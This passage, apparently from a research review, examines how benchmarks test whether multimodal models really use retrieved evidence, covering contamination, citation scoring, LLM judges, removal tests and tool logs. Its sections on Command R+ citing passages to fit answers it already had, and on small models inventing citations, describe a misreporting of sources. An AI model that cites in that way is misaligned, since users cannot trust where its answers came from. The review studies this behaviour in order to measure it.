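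The examples are more convincing than the exact percentages. One claim is that Ronald Reagan signed a law in 1986 requiring emergency rooms to treat people regardless of immigration status. Another is about who gets a free television licence in Britain, under a policy from 2020. A third is that Barron Trump announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. This can be doubted without recent news, because senators must be at least 30 and he was born in 2006. His age doesn't prove that he made no announcement, but it is enough for a model to reach the marked verdict.

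### The effect on scores

He and colleagues then ran each model inside DEFAME, with web search, and compared its results on the claims flagged for that model with its results on the rest. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones. The last column gives results on a controlled set of 154 claims that none of the three measures had flagged for any of the six models.

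| Model | Macro-F1, flagged claims (%) | Macro-F1, other claims (%) | Drop in points | Macro-F1, controlled set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 61.22 | 49.88 | 11.34 | 48.75 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 61.07 | 52.50 | 8.57 | 50.88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.68 | 52.81 | 4.87 | 51.66 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.48 | 47.16 | 10.31 | 47.04 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.41 | 46.82 | 9.59 | 39.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.79 | 52.57 | 2.22 | 55.93 |

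Every model scored higher on its flagged claims than on the others, by up to 11.34 points, though the differences for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 could be due to chance. Gemini 3.0 Flash leads on the flagged claims and GPT-5.2 on the others. He et al. conclude that contamination inflates scores and distorts rankings.

The 11.34 points are the gap between two groups of claims, so a score on the full benchmark is inflated by less. Qwen's accuracy was 74.62 percent on its flagged claims and 63.74 percent on the rest. Since 29.30 percent of the claims were flagged, including the flagged claims raises its overall accuracy by about 3.2 points, the largest such effect for any of the six models.

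The rankings are also less certain than they look. Each model has a different set of flagged claims, so the first column doesn't compare the models on the same task. On the other claims, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro score within a third of a point of each other.

Every score is below 56 percent on the controlled set, which is the same for all models. The set has 105 refuted claims, 30 without enough evidence and only 19 supported ones, so a few verdicts on supported claims can change a model's Macro-F1 noticeably. Always answering "refuted" would get 68.2 percent of the claims right, more than any model did, although its Macro-F1 would be only 27 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher here than on its own flagged claims, the opposite of what would be expected from contamination. Because the filter removed 83 percent of the benchmark, the remaining claims may be unusually obscure,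 as with the filters for visual questions.

### Known claims or easy claims

The flagged claims may be easier to check. Well-known facts are more likely to be in a model's training data, but they are also easier to find online, so a model with search could do better on the emergency-room law than on a rumour from last week even if it had memorised neither.

He and colleagues compared embeddings of the flagged and unflagged claims to check that they were similar in topic and style, but similar claims can still differ greatly in difficulty. They also found that models changed direction less often when searching for evidence on flagged claims. Gemini 3.0 Pro made 1.22 changes per flagged claim and 1.54 per unflagged claim. He and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge lets a model go straight to the right evidence, but searches on easy claims would also be short.

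The data could help separate the two explanations. Some claims were flagged for Qwen but not for GPT-4o mini. If both models do better on these than on claims flagged for neither, the claims are probably easier. If only Qwen does better, its knowledge is the more likely cause. Testing both models on both groups of claims without search would show directly how many verdicts each can reach on its own.

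Some of the flags are also wrong. Two annotators labelled 180 of the claims, and the embedding models' flags matched their labels 75.6 and 82.2 percent of the time. He and colleagues chose the 0.6 threshold using the same 180 claims, so agreement on new claims would probably be a little lower. They don't report agreement for the combined rule, which is stricter and so should flag fewer claims by mistake but miss more. Both kinds of error would tend to shrink the difference between the two groups, so they are unlikely to explain the drops.

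The reliance on text is a bigger limitation for a multimodal benchmark. The models wrote their articles from the claim's text alone, and the extracted evidence was text even when the human fact-checker had analysed a picture. A model might be able to recognise a photograph and identify its source, yet produce nothing about it when given only the claim's text. The test could therefore miss contamination in the claims where images matter most.

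### When the system can search

A model's training data ends at a fixed date, but a system with search can find pages published later, including a fact-checker's verdict on the claim. DEFAME blocks major fact-checking sites, and both DEFAME and VeriTaS accept only pages published before the claim's date. This date limit is approximate in ClaimReview2024+, as it is in AVerImaTeC, because some claims are listed under the date of the fact-check instead of their own.

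Even in the no-evidence run, a model may have information from after its official cutoff. Developers can update a closed model after that date, as Quelle and Bovet suspected, and its service may search the web automatically even when the tester supplies no documents. A tester has to switch off such search tools and record the exact version of the model.

With these precautions, fresh claims make it harder for a model to answer from a remembered verdict. The model can still answer without using the documents it retrieved, by relying on older facts, the claim's wording, the picture or a habit of answering "false". Comparing its scores with and without search provides evidence that it used them, and fresh claims make this comparison more informative because they leave more errors for search to correct. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy in early 2026 rose by 27 points with search, so the search results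 must have changed many of its verdicts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 14 points while its squared error stayed about the same, so search corrected some verdicts but made other mistakes larger.

These benchmarks also become outdated as new models are released. XFacta was last updated in August 2025, so, as He and colleagues note, newer models may have trained on all of it. Rothermel and colleagues consider only the latest quarter of VeriTaS generally suitable for ranking models.

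## Citations and records of what the model opened

A benchmark can also require a model to cite the passage or picture behind each statement, or it can log what the model opens. Both need only a single run, so they take far less work than repeating every question with altered evidence. But the model generates its citations along with the rest of the answer, and they may not show where the answer came from.

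### Choosing passages and pictures

*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Generation for Document Question Answering* (Dong, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models choose what to cite. Its benchmark, MMDocRAG, has 4,055 questions about 222 documents averaging 67 pages. Models drafted most of the questions and answers, and expert annotators revised them.

In the harder of two versions, the model receives 12 text passages and 8 images of tables, charts or figures. On average, 2.7 of these 20 items are gold evidence, and the rest are distractors that a search ranked as similar to the question or answer. The model writes an answer that cites passages by number and inserts images where they are relevant. One question is how many women in the third wave of a survey never listened to the radio. The answer, 1,115, is the product of the sample size (4,021), the share of women (49.8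 percent) and the share of women who never listened (55.7 percent), each from a different image.

Dong and colleagues score the selection by precision (the share of chosen items that are gold), recall (the share of gold items chosen) and F1, which combines the two. The overall F1 below is not a plain average of the image and text scores.

| Model | Image precision / recall | Image F1 | Text precision / recall | Text F1 | Overall F1 |
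|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2 / 84.5 | 80.7 | 42.9 / 66.0 | 52.0 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8 / 89.9 | 78.0 | 35.0 / 72.8 | 47.3 | 65.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.9 / 82.7 | 75.2 | 35.6 / 68.9 | 46.9 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.0 / 14.5 | 23.2 | 31.3 / 11.0 | 16.3 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 76.6 / 68.7 | 72.4 | 44.0 / 3.3 | 6.5 | 58.6 |

GPT-4.1 had the highest overall score of the 60 models tested, but two groups of annotators scored about 90 when the researchers compared the groups' choices on 500 questions.

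Text scores are lower partly because the task is harder. About 10 percent of the passages are gold, compared with 20 percent of the images. The gold text citations may also be incomplete. A language model added them after the answer was drafted, choosing from the top 20 passages in a search. Experts checked that the chosen passages supported the answer, but other passages may support it too.

The overall score can hide a serious weakness. Fine-tuning taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B to insert the right images, but the model almost stopped citing passages. Its overall F1 rose from 16.6 to 58.6, while its text recall fell from 11.0 to 3.3 percent.

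A model can get a good image score on MMDocRAG without seeing the images. When Dong and colleagues replaced each image with a written description, GPT-4.1's image F1 was 79.3, almost the same as with the images themselves. MMDocRAG therefore tests the useful skill of picking out relevant items, but a model could pick the right chart from its description and still take the number from memory.

### Language models as judges of long answers

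Long answers are hard to score by word overlap, so benchmarks often use a language model as the judge. MMDocRAG's judge rates each answer from 0 to 5 on fluency, citation quality, the fit between text and images, reasoning and factual accuracy. GPT-4.1 averaged 4.14, nearly matching the two annotator groups, which averaged 4.17 and 4.23, although its selection F1 was about 20 points lower. The average hides some of the difference, since GPT-4.1 scored 4.61 for fluency but only 3.75 for citation quality.

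MM-RAGChecker, the checking tool in Ji's MRAG-Suite, gives more detail by judging one claim at a time:

1. Simple rules and a language model split the answer into small claims.
2. A judge model compares each claim with up to three retrieved images and three retrieved passages, and decides whether each item supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
3. A claim counts as supported if at least one item supports it, even if others contradict it.

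The two main scores are

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims in the answer

claim recall = reference claims that appear in the answer / all reference claims

In Ji's illustration, an answer correctly describes a marmot's appearance and habitat but omits that it lives at high altitude. Suppose that answer makes five claims and four are supported, so its faithfulness is 0.80. If it includes three of the four claims in the reference answer, its claim recall is 0.75. Claim recall complements faithfulness because a model could get perfect faithfulness by making a single safe claim.

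Because of the third step, high faithfulness doesn't show that a model used its evidence. If a model describes a marmot entirely from memory and a retrieved photograph happens to agree, the claim counts as supported. Ji also counts the photograph as "used", and reports on this basis that the model LLaVA used about 2.1 of every 10 retrieved items, but that figure is the number of items that agreed with something in the answer.

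Another of Ji's scores, "self-knowledge", is meant to find claims that did not rely on retrieval. As defined, it counts supported claims that no retrieved item supports. The rule in the third step makes such claims impossible, yet the published scores reach 17.2 percent in the main results, so the actual calculation must differ from the definition. Other figures are also inconsistent, which makes the method more useful than the published numbers. On MRAG-Bench, 62.6 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's claims are listed as supported and 45.2 percent as unsupported, which adds up to more than 100 percent.

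Ji doesn't report how often the judge agrees with people, but acknowledges that such judges can differ from experts in specialised cases. The paper's only agreement figure, a kappa of 0.74, is for two annotators who decided whether questions were ambiguous. The lack of a figure for the judge matters because AVerImaTeC's judge, which compares submitted evidence with a gold list, agreed only weakly with human raters.

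### Citations that fit an answer after the fact

Ji's "faithfulness" checks only for support, not for the causal effect that Wallat and colleagues also require of a faithful citation. They looked for signs of post-rationalization, or citing a document to fit an answer from memory, in Command R+, a text-only model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. Its standard procedure is to write an answer without citations and then a version with them. The experiment had three steps:

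1. Command R+ answered real users' questions from five retrieved Wikipedia passages and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage, where it stated nothing.
3. They asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

| Passage that received the phrase | Share cited for it |
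|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The percentages include only cases where the phrase appeared again in the new answer, which happened 63 to 70 percent of the time.

The paper gives good evidence that Command R+ often cites a passage because it contains the right words. Relevance matters too, since the model rarely cited random passages. But the paper's summary overstates the result when it describes up to 57 percent of citations as unfaithful. That figure is how often the model cited passages that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, so it doesn't show how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

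The experiment also does not show that the answers came from memory. Command R+ may have taken "Emperor penguin" from the original passage and cited the altered one as extra support. A passage about large penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" could also seem to answer a question about the biggest penguin.

Multimodal citation benchmarks have concentrated on correctness. In *MAVIS* (2025), the model writes search queries about a given image, retrieves text and images, and writes a long answer with citations. In *MMLongCite*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) skip the search and supply long collections of images, video frames and passages, each with a number to cite. They tested 28 models on 2,280 examples, using GPT-5.2 to judge both the answers and the citations. The scores below are out of 100.

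| Model | Task | Answer correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Finding a detail among many images | 84.52 | 81.32 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Finding a detail among many images | 75.45 | 67.36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Finding a detail among many images | 51.23 | 17.92 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Combining several sources | 42.83 | 67.88 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude from results like Qwen2.5-VL-7B's that small models tend to invent citations instead of basing their answers on the evidence. Guessing probably explains some of the gap. More than half of the questions in that task come from Visual Haystacks, a set of yes-or-no questions, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 52.62 on that part, close to chance. The model may also have found the right picture but given the wrong number for it. Gemma-4-E4B had the opposite problem, often citing the right sources but getting the answer wrong.

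Letting a model reason before answering can also raise its correctness while lowering its citation recall. On single-document questions, reasoning raised MiMo-VL-7B-RL's correctness from 55.31 to 61.64 but lowered its citation recall from 45.95 to 33.08. The model may have needed less of the evidence, or it may have used just as much and cited less. A tester would have to change the evidence to find out which.

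### Removing the cited document

Deng and colleagues' removal test for fact-checking can be adapted to whole documents. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, do this for text questions with ten retrieved documents, removing each in turn. They measure how much the wording of the answer and the list of citations change, then sort the documents into four groups:

| | Removal has a large effect | Removal has little effect |
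|---|---|---|
| **Cited** | Used | "Hallucinated citation" |
| **Not cited** | Influential but uncited | Low influence |

In one worked example, the question is whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. One cited document had little effect on the output, while seven uncited ones changed it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the cutoff for a large effect is usually the median effect for that question, so about half of the documents will count as influential whatever the model does. A change of wording also counts as an effect, even if the answer is still "yes".

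The method also needs 11 runs per question when there are ten documents, so Faizan and Alharthi turned off document removal for their full test of 7,405 questions. That test can show whether the citations matched the gold documents, but not whether the cited documents affected the answers.

A tester also has to allow for variation between runs. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say (2026)* studies a model that forecasts events from news articles, and compares the effect of removing an article with the change from running the same prompt twice. Over 1,303 removals, the change in the forecast correlated at only 0.215 with the change in the model's written reasoning. The reasoning was therefore a poor guide to which articles moved the forecast, although the study measured changes in reasoning by comparing wording, which can change when the argument doesn't.

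Removal can miss real use when two documents contain the same information. Suppose a model has to say when a church was finished, and the search finds an article and a photograph of a plaque that both give 1887:

| Evidence in the input | Answer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1900 |
| Article only | 1887 |
| Photograph only | 1887 |
| Both | 1887 |

When the model has both the article and the photograph, removing either one doesn't change the answer. Each appears to have no influence, although together they corrected the answer. *MaxShapley (2025)* describes this problem and compares removal with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that adds the documents in every possible order and averages the difference each one makes. The article corrects the answer when it is added first and changes nothing when it is added second, so it gets half the credit, and the photograph gets the other half.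 With ten documents, however, this method requires an answer for each of 1,024 combinations.

Duplicates like these are common in multimodal retrieval, where a chart may come with a caption that states its main number, or a screenshot with a text copy of the same page. Removing the picture but leaving the caption would make the picture look useless. Grouping items that give the same answer and removing the whole group guards against this, and takes less computation than the Shapley value.

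The model's memory can also duplicate the evidence. If the model has already memorized that the church dates from 1887, removing the article and the photograph won't change its answer, whether or not it used them. Altering them is more informative. If the tester changes the date to 1902 in the article and 1915 in the photograph, the answer shows which source the model followed, if either. But the source a model follows when the two conflict may not be the one it relied on when they agreed. Changing both dates to 1902 avoids the conflict and tests the two sources together.

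### Logs of searches and opened files

Models that use tools also leave a log of each search they run and each file and image they open. Unlike a citation, the log doesn't depend on the model's own account of what it did.

*VIALS-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) shows that two models can score about the same even when one makes far more tool calls. The benchmark has 161 tasks about scientific images, which models can inspect by running code and using tools. Each task comes with its images, so the benchmark doesn't test retrieval. Each model tries every task three times, and its score is the share of tasks it gets right all three times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol 59 percent, a difference of about two tasks, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task.

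One task asks for the molecular weight of a faint protein spot, number 22, in an image of a gel. The correct range is 40 to 50 kilodaltons (kDa).

| Model | Turns | What the log shows | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | Opened the image and one enlargement | 40–50 kDa |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | Enlarged the area, measured the scale and calculated the weight | 40–50 kDa |
| Grok 4.7 | 27 | Viewed 20 images, with grids and reference lines | 50–70 kDa |

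The content of Grok 4.7's log is more useful than its count of image views, which would rank it as the most careful of the three. In its last marked-up picture, Grok 4.7 circled the printed "22" and the tip of the arrow, and it cited this label to justify its answer. Artificial Analysis suggests that it read the label's position instead of the spot's. Claude Sonnet 5.5's measurements fit this explanation, since they put the label at about 53 kDa and the spot at 48.7 kDa.

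A log that records only file creation doesn't show whether the model saw an image it made. GPT-6 Astra, for example, created its enlargement in one turn and opened it in the next. Even when a log shows that the model opened an image, the image may not have affected the answer.

A log is more useful for ruling out that a model used a source than for proving that it did. If a system with search gives the right date but never received a page, search summary or image containing it, the date must have come from memory, a guess or an inference from something else. VDR-Bench's entity recall applies this idea to multimodal search.

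When the log contains the answer, it shows which items to alter. The tester can save the search results from the first run, change the date in every item that gives it, and supply the altered copies in a second run. Without the saved results, the model might search differently the second time and find other pages.

Each version also needs several runs. In VIALS-AA, Kimi K3.1 Pro got about three-quarters of the tasks right at least once but only 45 percent right every time. On roughly 30 percent of the tasks, its result changed even with the same evidence, so one changed answer after an edit would be only a weak sign that the edit caused it.
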